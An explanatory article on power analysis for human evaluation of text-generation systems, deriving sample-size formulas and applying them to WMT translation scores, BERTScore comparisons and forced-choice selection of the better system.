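# How many human judgements it takes to rank two text-generation systems

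## How scores from annotators become a verdict on two systems

Human evaluation is the usual way to compare systems that produce text, such as translation, summarisation and chat systems. Researchers draw a sample of inputs, run both systems on them and pay annotators to score the outputs. The scale may have five points or, as in much translation research, run from 0 to 100. The researchers then average each system's scores, and most readers assume the system with the higher average is better.

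It is risky to infer from a higher average score that one system is better than another. Other inputs or annotators would have produced different averages, and the order of two similar systems might have been reversed. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, describes an evaluation score as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity" and notes that on a benchmark of a few thousand items, a 2-point gap in accuracy is often within the noise. Averages of human scores are noisy too, and each additional score costs money.

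Power analysis calculates how many scores a study needs to rank two systems reliably, given how much scores vary, how small a difference matters and how often the researcher accepts being wrong. Many funders of clinical research require it before a trial starts, Hickey, Grant and colleagues note in *Statistical primer* (2018), a guide for heart surgeons. Hardly anyone does it in text generation. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent conference papers that used human evaluation on long generated texts. None had used power analysis to choose a sample size, and only 9 per cent reported statistical metrics. Among the papers that gave a sample size, the median was 170.

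### A comparison in round numbers

A segment is one unit of output that annotators judge, usually a sentence or a summary. A judgement is one annotator's score for one segment, and a system score is the mean of the judgements on a system's outputs. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) defines a system's true quality as the average it would get from infinitely many human judgements. The true difference, δ, is the gap between two systems' true qualities. Nobody can observe δ, so a study has only the observed difference, which is the gap between two system scores computed from finite samples.

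Judgements of a single system vary because some outputs are better than others (segment-quality variance) and because the same output gets different scores (annotator noise). These two sources add up to the judgement variance, σ². Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is roughly how far a single score typically is from the system's mean.

Suppose annotators give 400 judgements to each of two systems on a 0–100 scale, one judgement per segment. System A averages 72, system B averages 70, and the standard deviation, σ, is 20 for both. These numbers are invented, and they make the systems a little easier to tell apart than in real translation campaigns, where standard deviations lie between 26 and 30.

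Each system's average differs from the mean of unlimited judgements by a sampling error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n judgements has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n for the mean. The standard error of each mean is therefore σ/√n, here 20/√400 = 1 point. The difference between the two means includes both sampling errors, so its variance is σ²/n + σ²/n and its standard error is σ√(2/n), here 20 × √(2/400) = 1.414 points.

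The observed gap is 2 points, with a standard error of 1.414. To decide whether this is evidence of a real difference, the researcher starts from the null hypothesis that the two systems are equally good, δ = 0. If they are, 95 per cent of repeated studies would find a gap within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which is 1.96 × 1.414 = 2.77 points. A researcher who declares a difference only when the gap exceeds 2.77 points in either direction will raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of studies of equal systems. This accepted false-alarm rate is the significance level, α. The observed gap is below the threshold. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large between equal systems, is 0.16.

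A difference below 2.77 points does not show that the systems are equal. If A really is 2 points better, observed differences scatter around 2, and one passes 2.77 only if sampling error adds more than 0.77 points, or 0.77/1.414 = 0.55 standard errors. With 400 judgements per system, about 29 per cent of studies would therefore get a significant result, and about seven in ten would miss the real difference. The probability of a significant result when a difference of a given size exists is called the study's power.

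Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the true difference. With 400 judgements, a gap must exceed 2.77 points to be significant, so every significant estimate of a true 2-point advantage overstates it by a factor of at least 2.77/2 = 1.39. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe a similar case, in which two classifiers' true accuracies differ by 2 percentage points. With 500 test items, the power is about 0.25 and the significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is close to 0.80 and the factor falls to 1.1.

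In very small studies, even the direction of a significant result may be wrong. With 25 judgements per system instead of 400, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/25) = 5.66, so a difference must exceed 1.96 × 5.66 = 11.1 points to be significant. If A is truly 2 points better, 5.4 per cent of studies find A significantly better and 1.0 per cent find B significantly better. About one in six significant results, 1.0/(5.4 + 1.0), therefore favours the wrong system.

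### The sample-size formula

To plan a study, the researcher fixes α, the power, σ and the smallest δ worth detecting, then solves for n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the solution by considering an observed difference, c, that lies exactly on the threshold of significance. This difference has to meet two conditions.

The first concerns false alarms. If the systems are equal, an observed difference should land beyond c, on either side of zero, with probability α. That puts c at

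c = z₁₋α/₂ × σ√(2/n)

Here z_p is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For α = 0.05, the subscript is 1 − α/2 = 0.975 and z is 1.960. The α is halved because a false alarm can favour either system.

The second condition concerns misses. Write β for the accepted probability of missing a difference that exists, so that power is 1−β. If the true difference is δ, the observed one should exceed c with probability 1−β, which means that c must lie z₁₋β standard errors below δ:

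c = δ − z₁₋β × σ√(2/n)

For power 0.80 this z is 0.842, and for power 0.95 it is 1.645. (Strictly, a significant result in the wrong direction also counts towards power, but at these levels its probability is negligible.) Both expressions equal c, so they equal each other, and moving the z terms to one side gives

δ = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) × σ√(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of judgements per system:

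n = 2σ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / δ²

With σ = 20, δ = 2, α = 0.05 and power 0.80, the bracket is (1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85, and n = 2 × 20² × 7.85 / 2² = 1,570. That is almost four times the 400 judgements in the example, and the two systems together need 3,140. For power 0.95, the bracket is (1.960 + 1.645)² = 13.0, and n = 2 × 20² × 13.0 / 2² = 2,600. Cutting the rate of misses from one in five to one in twenty therefore requires about two thirds more judgements.

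Power of 0.80 became a popular target through the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss, which gives β = 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, point out that Cohen offered this weighting as a reasonable default for behavioural research, not a universal rule. The four-to-one ratio has no special justification in translation or summarisation either.

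When the budget fixes n, the equation for δ, one line before the formula for n, gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that the study detects with the chosen power. For 400 judgements per system, a σ of 20 and power 0.80, it is 2.802 × 1.414 = 3.96 points. If n is instead 170, the median sample from Mei and colleagues, it rises to 2.802 × 20 × √(2/170) = 6.1 points.

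Because δ enters the formula squared, halving it quadruples n. With σ = 20 and α = 0.05, the judgements per system come to 800/δ² times the bracket:

| True difference δ | Power 0.80 | Power 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 50 × 7.85 ≈ 393 | 50 × 13.0 = 650 |
| 2 points | 200 × 7.85 = 1,570 | 200 × 13.0 = 2,600 |
| 1 point | 800 × 7.85 = 6,280 | 800 × 13.0 = 10,400 |
| 0.5 points | 3,200 × 7.85 = 25,120 | 3,200 × 13.0 = 41,600 |

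This growth follows an inverse square, although Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) call it exponential in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*. They say three things determine statistical power: the true difference between the systems, the variance of judgements and the number of judgements. A researcher using a standard annotation method has little control over the first two and so ends up buying more judgements.

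The number of judgements needed depends on δ and σ only through their ratio, δ/σ, so statisticians often quote that ratio, called the standardised effect size. A difference of two points with a standard deviation of 20 gives 2/20 = 0.1, half the 0.2 that Cohen labelled "small". Naqvi and colleagues report that the ratio is often 0.1 to 0.3 when education researchers compare two active teaching methods, rather than one method with no teaching, and that the worst shortages of power occur in such studies. Comparing two good translation systems is like comparing two active teaching methods.

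### Three assumptions behind the t-test

This formula usually goes with the two-sample t-test, which divides the observed difference by its estimated standard error. The textbook version assumes normally distributed scores, equal variance in the two groups, and independent judgements.

Single scores are often not normally distributed, but this hardly matters because the test compares means. Most translation scores are high, with a tail of low ones because severe errors are rare. Wei and colleagues therefore simulate them as 100 minus a variable from the gamma distribution, which is lopsided. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent scores is close to normal for almost any distribution of single scores. Skewness, the standard measure of lopsidedness, is smaller for the mean of n scores than for single scores by a factor of √n. If single scores have a skewness of −2, which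 is severe, the mean of 400 of them has a skewness of −2/√400 = −0.1.

The formula also uses normal z-values where an exact calculation would use the slightly wider t-distribution. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* treats this as acceptable from about 30 per group. Even near that size, the difference is small. In Hickey and colleagues' example of a blood-pressure trial with a standard deviation of 10 and a difference of 7, the formula gives 2 × 10² × 7.85 / 7² = 32.04, or 33 patients per group after rounding up, while exact software gives 34. The discrepancy is negligible for studies with hundreds of judgements.

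Unequal variances need only a small repair. Put the two systems' own variances in place of 2σ²:

n = (σ_A² + σ_B²)(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / δ²

If one system's scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the other's 25, the variances sum to 225 + 625 = 850, compared with 800 when both standard deviations are 20. For δ = 2 and power 0.80, the number of judgements needed per system rises from 1,570 to 850 × 7.85 / 4 = 1,668.

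The derivation assumed that judgements are independent when it added up the variances of single judgements in the first step. Human evaluations break this assumption most often, because the usual way of running them breaks it. Among the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the most common arrangement was three annotators. With so few people, each annotator supplies a large share of the judgements, so one harsh annotator lowers many scores. Three scores for the same summary are not independent either, since all three depend on how good that summary is. The sentences of one document also tend to be good or bad together.

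Miller measured the effect of such grouping on an automatic test of reading comprehension with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error that allowed for the grouping was 3.05 times the naive one. Because the standard error falls with the square root of n, the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 9,622 / 3.05² ≈ 1,030 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) treats sample sizes from formulas that assume independence as best-case limits, since dependence between judgements can only lower the effective number. Scoring both systems on the same inputs creates a different, helpful dependence, because the difficulty of an input partly cancels out in the difference between their scores. For most human evaluations, then, a formula that treats every judgement as independent gives a minimum for n.

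### Choosing σ and δ before the study

The z-values come from a table. The researcher has to find the other two inputs, and they call for different treatment.

Estimates of σ usually come from earlier data. If a previous campaign used the same task, scale and kind of annotator, its standard deviation is a reasonable estimate for the next one. Hickey and colleagues caution that the old data must resemble the planned study. If no comparable data exist, a pilot is enough. With 50 judgements per system, 100 in total, the relative error in an estimate of σ is about 1/√(2 × 98) = 7 per cent for roughly normal scores, and somewhat more for skewed ones. Because n grows with σ², a 7 per cent error in σ changes n by about 14 per cent, which is acceptable for planning.

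The same pilot is nearly useless for estimating δ. Its standard error for the difference is 20 × √(2/50) = 4 points, twice the 2-point difference in the example. If the pilot overestimated the difference by one standard error, it would show 6 points, and the formula would give 800 × 7.85 / 36 ≈ 174 judgements per system instead of the 1,570 needed. For studies in which people vote for one of two outputs, Lee recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and using the observed difference in the sample-size formula. Naqvi and colleagues list this as a pitfall and reserve pilots for estimating variability and checking practical matters such as drop-out. The calculation above supports their advice, at least for differences small enough to make sample size a problem.

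Published differences are a poor substitute, because journals favour significant results, and significant results from small studies tend to be too large. Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper bounds and would rather researchers set δ to the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For a translation system, that is the smallest gain in points that would justify users switching to it. Hickey and colleagues say that a statistician cannot decide what this difference is, and they admit that it is difficult to get a usable answer from the people who can.

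Often no single value of δ is defensible. Card and colleagues recommend computing power for a range of possible values, and the table above can be used this way. If the plausible differences run from 1 to 4 points, the number of judgements per system needed for power 0.80 falls from 6,280 to 393. A researcher who can afford 1,500 judgements per system knows in advance that the evaluation will almost certainly detect a 4-point difference, will probably detect a 2-point difference, and probably won't detect a 1-point difference. For this reason, Wei and colleagues suggest describing an evaluation by its minimum detectable difference. The planner then doesn't have to guess δ and only has to decide whether smaller differences would change any decision.

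### Why power calculated afterwards misleads

After a non-significant result, software may report "observed power", the power the study would have if the true difference equalled the observed one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) showed that this figure adds nothing to the p-value, because each determines the other. In the example, the observed gap was 2 points, or 1.41 standard errors. That ratio alone fixes both the p-value, at 0.16, and the observed power, at 29 per cent. A result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50 per cent, so a non-significant t-test on a few hundred judgements will always look underpowered, whether or not the systems differ.

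Some researchers argued that a non-significant result with high observed power supports the null hypothesis. Hoenig and Heisey found the opposite. Of two non-significant studies, the one with higher observed power has the smaller p-value, so it gives stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. A quarter of a century later, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* still lists observed power as a common reporting error.

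An alternative is a confidence interval, the range of true differences that the data do not rule out. In the example, the interval is 2 ± 2.77 points, or −0.77 to 4.77, so B may be slightly better, or A may be better by as much as nearly 5 points.

The minimum detectable difference describes a study's design and does not set an upper limit on the true difference once the scores are in. Wei and colleagues suggest that when a comparison fails to reach significance, the true difference is probably smaller than this minimum, but Hoenig and Heisey reject that inference as well. With 400 judgements per system, the minimum detectable difference at power 0.80 is 3.96 points, yet the interval extends to 4.77. The data are therefore compatible with a difference that the study had a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting.

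Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that critics of observed power have made people suspicious of every power calculation done after data collection. The objection is fair up to a point. Observed power is flawed because it takes δ from the observed difference, not because it is calculated after the study. If 2 points is the smallest difference that matters to users, 400 judgements per system gave 29 per cent power to detect it, whether that power is calculated before or after the study. Such low power is a good reason to plan a larger study, but it is a poor substitute for the interval from −0.77 to 4.77 when interpreting the scores already collected.

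## Crowd scores for machine translation: ten thousand judgements for one point

Machine translation has plenty of data for this calculation because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest every year and publishes the human scores. Wei and Jia analysed 261 systems that translated into English in the contests of 2016 to 2019. Comparing each system only with others from the same year and language pair gives 1,324 pairs of systems. WMT had collected about 1,300 to 5,600 judgements per system, depending on the year and the language.

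The annotators were a mix of crowdworkers and researchers. Each saw an English output next to an English reference translation and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the output "adequately expresses the meaning of the reference translation". Researchers call this method direct assessment. It requires no knowledge of the source language, so annotators are easy to find, but they can't tell when the reference is wrong. Wei and Jia used raw scores, so one point here is one point on the annotators' 100-point scale.

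### Splitting the variance

In 2019 the standard deviation of single judgements was 28.81 points, more than a quarter of the scale. Part of that spread is annotator noise, and Knowles and Lo (2024) give several reasons for it in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*. An annotator may lack the context to tell whether a translation is correct or only possibly correct. The ideal translation in one dialect may be an error in another. The same annotator may also score inconsistently.

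The law of total variance separates this noise from segment-quality variance. Write H for a judgement, μ for the system's true quality, and P for the segment's expected score, which is the average it would get from unlimited annotators. The distance of a judgement from μ then has two pieces:

H − μ = (H − P) + (P − μ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each piece plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because the judgements of any one segment average out to its P. That leaves

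Var(H) = E[(H − P)²] + Var(P)

The first term on the right is annotator noise, and the second is segment-quality variance. Suppose a system translates two segments, and annotators score one translation 90 or 70 equally often and the other 50 or 30 equally often. The overall mean is 60, and the four scores lie 30, 10, −10 and −30 points from it, so the total variance is (900 + 100 + 100 + 900)/4 = 500. The expected scores for the two segments are 80 and 40, each 20 points from the mean, so the segment-quality variance is 400. Every score lies 10 points from its segment's expected score, so the noise variance is 100, and the two terms add up to the total of 500.

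Nobody can observe P for a real segment, but two judgements of the same output are enough to estimate the noise. If an output gets 80 and 60, the sample variance of the two scores is (80 − 60)²/2 = 200. The output's quality doesn't affect this figure, since both scores share it. Most outputs in the WMT data have only one judgement, but Wei and Jia pooled the variances of those with more. For 2019 the noise has a standard deviation of 21.42, so two scores for the same translation typically differ by about √2 × 21.42 = 30 points. Subtracting the noise variance from the total variance leaves 28.81² − 21.42² = 830.0 − 458.8 = 371.2 for segment quality, a standard deviation of 19.27.

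Wei and Jia then imagine a "perfect annotator" who always gives a segment its expected score. This annotator's judgements still vary, with a standard deviation of 19.27, because the translations vary in quality. The ratio of the variance of real judgements to that of noise-free ones is 28.81²/19.27² = 2.24, so it takes about 2.24 real judgements to match the precision of one noise-free judgement. The expected scores are still the crowd's, so this annotator doesn't penalize errors that crowdworkers usually overlook. Wei and Jia suggest "noiseless crowdworker" as a better description than "perfect annotator".

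The same calculation for all four years, with noise shares computed as noise variance over total variance (for 2019, 458.8/830.0), gives:

| Year | Total standard deviation | Annotator noise | Segment quality | Noise share of variance | Real judgements per noise-free one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30.01 | 17.53 | 24.36 | 34% | 1.52 |
| 2017 | 29.65 | 22.96 | 18.76 | 60% | 2.50 |
| 2018 | 28.21 | 19.57 | 20.33 | 48% | 1.93 |
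| 2019 | 28.81 | 21.42 | 19.27 | 55% | 2.24 |

The total hardly changes, and Wei and colleagues report a similar 29.4 for the crowd scores of 2021. The split between segment quality and noise is much less stable, perhaps partly because of who supplied the repeated judgements. Two scores from the same person differ only through that person's inconsistency, so a habit of scoring harshly would count as segment quality rather than noise. Sample sizes for real annotators depend only on the total, so they are more trustworthy than those for the noise-free annotator.

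The split also helps in deciding whether to score new outputs or get second opinions on old ones. With k judgements on each of m segments, the variance of a system score is (371.3 + 458.8/k)/m. Spreading 1,200 judgements over 1,200 segments gives a variance of 830.1/1,200 = 0.69, or a standard error of 0.83 points. Collecting three judgements on each of 400 segments gives (371.3 + 152.9)/400 = 1.31, or a standard error of 1.14 points. Scoring new segments is better as long as any are left, because a second opinion reduces only the noise.

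### The price of one point

Wei and Jia set α at 0.05 and power at 0.95, for which the squared bracket in the sample-size formula is 13.0. To detect a true difference of one point, the noise-free annotator needs 2 × 19.27² × 13.0 / 1² ≈ 9,650 judgements per system. Real annotators need 2 × 28.81² × 13.0 / 1² ≈ 21,600. Dividing these two counts by δ² gives the other rows:

| True difference δ | Noise-free annotator (σ = 19.27) | Real annotators (σ = 28.81) |
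|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 38,600 | 86,400 |
| 1 point | 9,650 | 21,600 |
| 2 points | 2,410 | 5,400 |
| 3 points | 1,070 | 2,400 |
| 5 points | 386 | 864 |

Wei and Jia put the price of one point at "at least 10K perfect annotator judgments". Their wording leaves open whether that means each system or both together, but the standard deviations all but settle it. If 10,000 were the total, each system would have 5,000, and the formula would imply a standard deviation of √(5,000/(2 × 13.0)) = 13.9, well below the segment-quality figure for any of the four years. Read as a count per system, 10,000 fits. The yearly figures run from 2 × 18.76² × 13.0 ≈ 9,150 in 2017 to 2 × 24.36² × 13.0 ≈ 15,400 in 2016. (The later power analysis by Wei and colleagues counts both systems together, so anyone comparing the two papers has to halve its numbers.)

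Two labels in the 2021 paper can mislead someone trying to reproduce the result. One caption calls 19.27 the noise-free annotator's variance, but it is the standard deviation. Using it as the variance would reduce the number of judgements needed to detect a one-point difference to 2 × 19.27 × 13.0 = 501. The paper also sets β = 0.95 and calls it the false negative rate. A study with that rate would miss 95 per cent of real differences, so 0.95 has to be the power. Wei and colleagues use the standard definition of β a year later. Both papers describe the target as about 90 per cent accuracy, from 0.95 × 0.95, although it is far stricter than picking the better system nine times in ten.

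The formula also treats the two systems' scores as independent samples. Systems in a WMT contest translate the same test set, so annotators could score both on the same sentences, and the difficulty of the sentences would partly cancel out. This pairing can remove only the variance in segment quality. Even if it removed all of it, independent annotator noise would remain, and detecting a one-point difference would still take 2 × 21.42² × 13.0 ≈ 11,900 real judgements per system. For the 2019 crowd, pairing could therefore reduce the number needed from 21,600 to somewhere above 11,900. The noise-free annotator has no such minimum and might need far fewer than 9,650, so "at least" is too strong for a paired study.

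### Five systems within three points

Wei and Jia compare their counts with the 2019 Chinese–English contest, in which the top five systems differed by less than 3 points. If the true gap between first and fifth place were 3 points, detecting it would take 2,400 real judgements per system, which a large contest could collect. But the four gaps between neighbouring systems would then average 3/4 = 0.75 points, and detecting a gap of that size would take 21,600/0.75² = 38,400 judgements per system.

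WMT never collected nearly that many judgements. With the 2019 standard deviation and power 0.95, the minimum detectable difference is 3.605 × 28.81 × √(2/5,612) = 2.0 points for the largest sample in the data (5,612 judgements per system) and 3.605 × 28.81 × √(2/1,312) = 4.1 points for the smallest (1,312). Contests of this size can tell strong systems from weak ones but can't reliably rank the leaders.

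Wei and Jia are undecided about whether the missing judgements are worth paying for. Knowing that two systems differ by one point may not be useful. But many techniques in text generation bring small improvements, and researchers can't tell whether these techniques work unless they can detect differences that small. The problem is worst in ablation studies, which remove one component of a system at a time and compare versions that are nearly the same.

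### BERTScore and its 600 judgements

When human scores are this noisy, an automatic metric may choose the better system more often than a small human evaluation does. One such metric, BERTScore, uses the language model BERT to measure how similar an output is to a reference translation. Wei and Jia found that, averaged over the WMT pairs, BERTScore was as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 real judgements per system, or 300 noise-free ones.

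They used the bootstrap, which simulates repeat contests by drawing judgements at random, with replacement, from those already collected. For each pair of systems, they treated the system that won most of these contests as the truly better one. BERTScore's settled ranking was wrong for 8.6 per cent of pairs, or about 114 of 1,324. Simulated contests with the full number of human judgements picked the wrong system 4.7 per cent of the time. With fewer judgements that error rate rises, and it matches BERTScore's at about 600 per system. The older metric BLEU, which counts word sequences that the output shares with the reference, was wrong for 12.7 per cent of pairs, so it takes fewer human judgements to beat it.

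The break-even point is an average over easy and hard pairs. At power 0.95, a study with 600 judgements per system has a minimum detectable difference of 3.605 × 28.81 × √(2/600) = 6.0 points, so matching such a study isn't a demanding standard. The study does well on average because many pairs of contest entries are far apart. The bootstrap is also biased slightly towards the human scores, because the simulated contests are drawn from the same judgements that define the "true" ranking. If the original contest put two close systems in the wrong order, human scores that repeat the mistake are marked correct, while BERTScore is marked wrong for avoiding it. The real break-even point may therefore be higher than 600.

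A metric's low variance seems most attractive when two systems are close. BERTScore found a significant difference in more than half of the pairs for which human scores did not. But significance here means only that the same system would probably score higher again on new sentences. A bias towards one style of translation can make the metric score the wrong system higher, and adding sentences will not correct that.

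The comparison assumes that crowd scores are unbiased, since Wei and Jia define true quality as the average of unlimited crowd judgements. They acknowledge this assumption and list reasons to doubt it. In 2016, asking WMT annotators about grammar instead of meaning produced a different ranking, and professional linguists notice things that crowdworkers miss. At WMT in 2020, most metrics disagreed with the human verdict on one pair of systems, and a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics. Wei and Jia explain such cases by the high variance of human scores, but a biased crowd would also produce them. If the crowd is biased, some of BERTScore's 114 errors may not be errors, and some of its apparent successes may be mistakes it shares with the crowd.

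Metrics have improved much since 2021. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) compared them with human evaluators on WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024. The results suggest that metrics may have reached human parity, a claim the paper examines critically. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) introduced evaluators built on large language models, the best of which ranked translations better than human assessors at about a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. The figure of 600 judgements applies to BERTScore and the crowds of 2016–19, so a current metric would need its own estimate.

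### How WMT collects scores now

WMT first tried direct assessment in 2016 and made it the main format in 2017. It then kept adjusting the procedure, for instance by showing annotators each sentence in the context of its document. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) argued that these changes had departed so far from the original method's statistical assumptions that the rankings might not be valid.

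*Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) reports that in 2022 and 2023 WMT combined direct assessment with SQM, a rating scale with labelled quality levels. WMT then moved to error span annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark the errors in a translation before scoring it from 0 to 100. The 2025 contest used ESA for 14 language pairs (*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, 2026). The scale has the same end points as before, but the standard deviation of 28.81 comes from people who scored without marking errors first, so an ESA study should estimate σ from ESA scores.

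For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive evaluation, in which annotators see several systems' translations of the same text together. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had tested this in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators on 97 English–Japanese segments from the 2025 contest. When annotators saw three translations at once instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points.

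A rough calculation gives the effect of that second improvement. If the standard deviation of the noise fell in the same proportion, noise variance would fall to (17.0/20.0)² = 72 per cent of its old value. The judgement variance for the 2019 crowd would then be 371.3 + 0.72 × 458.8 = 701.6, and detecting a one-point difference would take 2 × 701.6 × 13.0 ≈ 18,200 judgements per system instead of 21,600. This is a useful reduction of about 16 per cent, but the number is still very large. The contrastive design should help more than this, because one annotator scores the competing translations of the same sentence, so the sentence's difficulty and the annotator's harshness partly cancel out.

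The leading systems remain very close. When Zouhar and colleagues showed translations one at a time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.4 and Algharb 80.1. Algharb led by 86.2 to 85.4 when translations of the same segments were shown two at a time, and Gemini led by 0.6 points when they were shown three at a time. WMT planned to judge weaker systems less and less often as the 2026 evaluation went on, which leaves more of the budget for close pairs like this one.

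## What "90 per cent accurate" demands: proving a difference or picking the better system

When two systems differ by one point, a noise-free annotator with the 2019 crowd's standard deviation of 19.27 needs to make about 9,650 judgements per system. Wei and Jia chose that count so that a verdict on the two systems would be at least 90 per cent accurate. About 1,220 judgements per system are enough for the better system to get the higher score in nine studies out of ten, which is what most readers will take "90 per cent accurate" to mean. The rest are needed to show that the difference is statistically significant, which not every decision requires.

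### Multiplying 0.95 by 0.95

The 90 per cent comes from (1−α) × power = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Here 1−α is the probability of finding no difference when the systems are equal, and power is the probability of detecting a difference when they are one point apart. The product is therefore the probability of getting two separate studies right, one of each kind, and not the accuracy of any single comparison.

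In a footnote, Wei and colleagues defend multiplying the two rates. They assume that two systems never have exactly the same quality, and their null hypothesis is that system A is better than system B. If researchers assign the labels A and B at random, this hypothesis is true for half of all pairs. That would justify averaging the rates, which gives (0.95 + 0.95)/2 = 0.95, but not multiplying them.

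As a lower bound, 90 per cent is correct but very loose. With 9,650 judgements per system, the standard error of the difference is 19.27 × √(2/9,650) = 0.277 points, so a true difference of one point is 1/0.277 = 3.6 standard errors. The worse system comes out ahead only if sampling error in its favour exceeds that difference. The probability that the better system has the higher mean, which is the study's sign accuracy, is therefore Φ(3.6) = 0.9998, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This implies about one wrong ranking in 6,000 studies.

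The 5 per cent of studies that fail to reach significance are inconclusive. Out of 10,000 studies, that is about 500, and the worse system would lead in only one or two of them.

### The count for a forced choice

Suppose the researcher skips the significance test and simply picks the system with the higher mean. The observed difference scatters around δ with standard error σ√(2/n), so it has the right sign with probability Φ(δ / (σ√(2/n))). For a sign accuracy of p, the expression in the brackets must equal z_p, the normal quantile of p. Solving for n gives

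n = 2σ²z_p² / δ²

This is the usual sample-size formula with one of its two z-values removed. For a sign accuracy of 90 per cent, z is 1.282 and n = 2 × 19.27² × 1.282² / 1² ≈ 1,220 judgements per system. For 95 per cent, z is 1.645 and n ≈ 2,010.

A study with 1,220 judgements per system usually fails to prove a difference. The true difference is 1.282 standard errors, but the observed difference must reach 1.960 to be significant, so the power is about Φ(1.282 − 1.960) = 0.25. The other three quarters of such studies give non-significant results, and the better system still leads in (0.90 − 0.25)/0.75 = 87 per cent of them. Wei and colleagues write that when the p-value is high, a comparison is effectively a coin toss and "no good decisions can be made". That is fair when the observed difference is close to zero, but too pessimistic about non-significant results in general.

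The forced-choice formula is a special case of a method Bechhofer published in 1954. Statisticians usually tested whether several means were equal, but Bechhofer proposed ranking the means instead, with a sample size set by the desired probability of a correct ranking. Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, explain the version for picking a single winner. The experimenter sets δ to the smallest difference worth detecting. Differences smaller than δ fall in the "indifference zone", where either system is an acceptable choice. The experimenter collects n = 2h²σ²/δ² observations from each of k systems and picks the system with the highest mean. With two systems, h equals z_p.

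With more than two systems, the best one has to beat every rival. The hardest case is when all k−1 rivals are exactly δ behind. The best system then wins if no rival closes that gap, which equals h standard errors, by chance. The rivals' chance gains have a pairwise correlation of ½ because the best system's sampling error enters all of them. So h is the value that the largest of the k−1 gains, measured in standard errors, stays below with probability p. For five systems and p = 0.90, h is 1.838, which gives 2 × 19.27² × 1.838² ≈ 2,510 judgements per system.

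If some rivals are less than δ behind the best system, the method may not pick the best, but Goldsman and colleagues show that its choice is still within δ of the best with probability at least p. That guarantee is useful in a close contest like the 2019 Chinese–English one. With real annotators and only the top five systems from that contest, a 90 per cent chance of choosing a system within a point of the best would take 2 × 28.81² × 1.838² ≈ 5,610 judgements per system. WMT's largest sample was 5,612. Proving the gaps between neighbouring systems would have taken 38,400.

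### What a forced choice gives up

When two systems are equal, a forced choice always produces a winner, while a significance test does so in only 5 per cent of studies. If a team tries 20 changes that have no effect and keeps every one that scores higher, it will keep about ten, compared with an average of 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 if it keeps only significant improvements. Keeping ten useless changes would be a serious failure in an ablation study.

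A declared winner is also less trustworthy when more of the comparisons are between equal systems. Suppose the systems are equal in half of all comparisons and one point apart in the other half. With 1,220 judgements per system, a forced choice declares a winner in every comparison, but only 0.5 × 0.90 = 45 per cent of those winners are really better. With 9,650 judgements per system and a significance test, 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50 per cent of comparisons produce a winner, and 0.475/0.50 = 95 per cent of those winners are really better.

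Exactly equal systems are probably rare, and Wei and colleagues assume in a footnote that they don't exist. If so, it is impossible to make the error of finding a difference between equal systems. The only remaining error is picking the worse system, which the forced-choice formula already controls. The footnote is therefore a better argument for 1,220 judgements than for 9,650.

A harder problem for the forced choice is that nobody knows δ. The sign accuracy of 90 per cent holds only if the true difference is at least one point. At half a point it falls to Φ(0.5 × 1.282) = 74 per cent, and at a tenth of a point to Φ(0.1 × 1.282) = 55 per cent. A researcher who reports only the winner hides how close the contest was. Adding a confidence interval is one remedy, and it requires no extra judgements. *Statistical selection* offers another by adding a preference threshold to Bechhofer's method,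 so that a study can end in a correct selection, a false selection or no selection.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn in *Beyond Power Calculations* that setting δ to the smallest difference that matters can make a study too small, because the true effect may be smaller still. A company that doesn't care about a half-point difference loses little by misjudging one, but a researcher who wants to know whether a technique works at all may miss a real improvement.

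### Matching the count to the decision

Medical statisticians faced the same choice decades ago. *Attitudes in clinical trials* (Armitage, 1998) summarises a 1967 argument by Schwartz and Lellouch that significance tests suit "explanatory" trials, which try to establish how a treatment works. A "pragmatic" trial has to end in a choice between treatments, so the relevant figure is the probability of choosing the worse one when the true difference exceeds a set amount.

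A scientific claim about a translation technique resembles an explanatory trial. Other researchers will build on the claim, and nobody has to act at once, so "not yet known" is an acceptable answer. A team that must deploy one of two finished systems that cost the same to run is in the opposite position. A forced choice suits this team because it must still choose after an inconclusive result, and it would then pick the system with the higher mean anyway.

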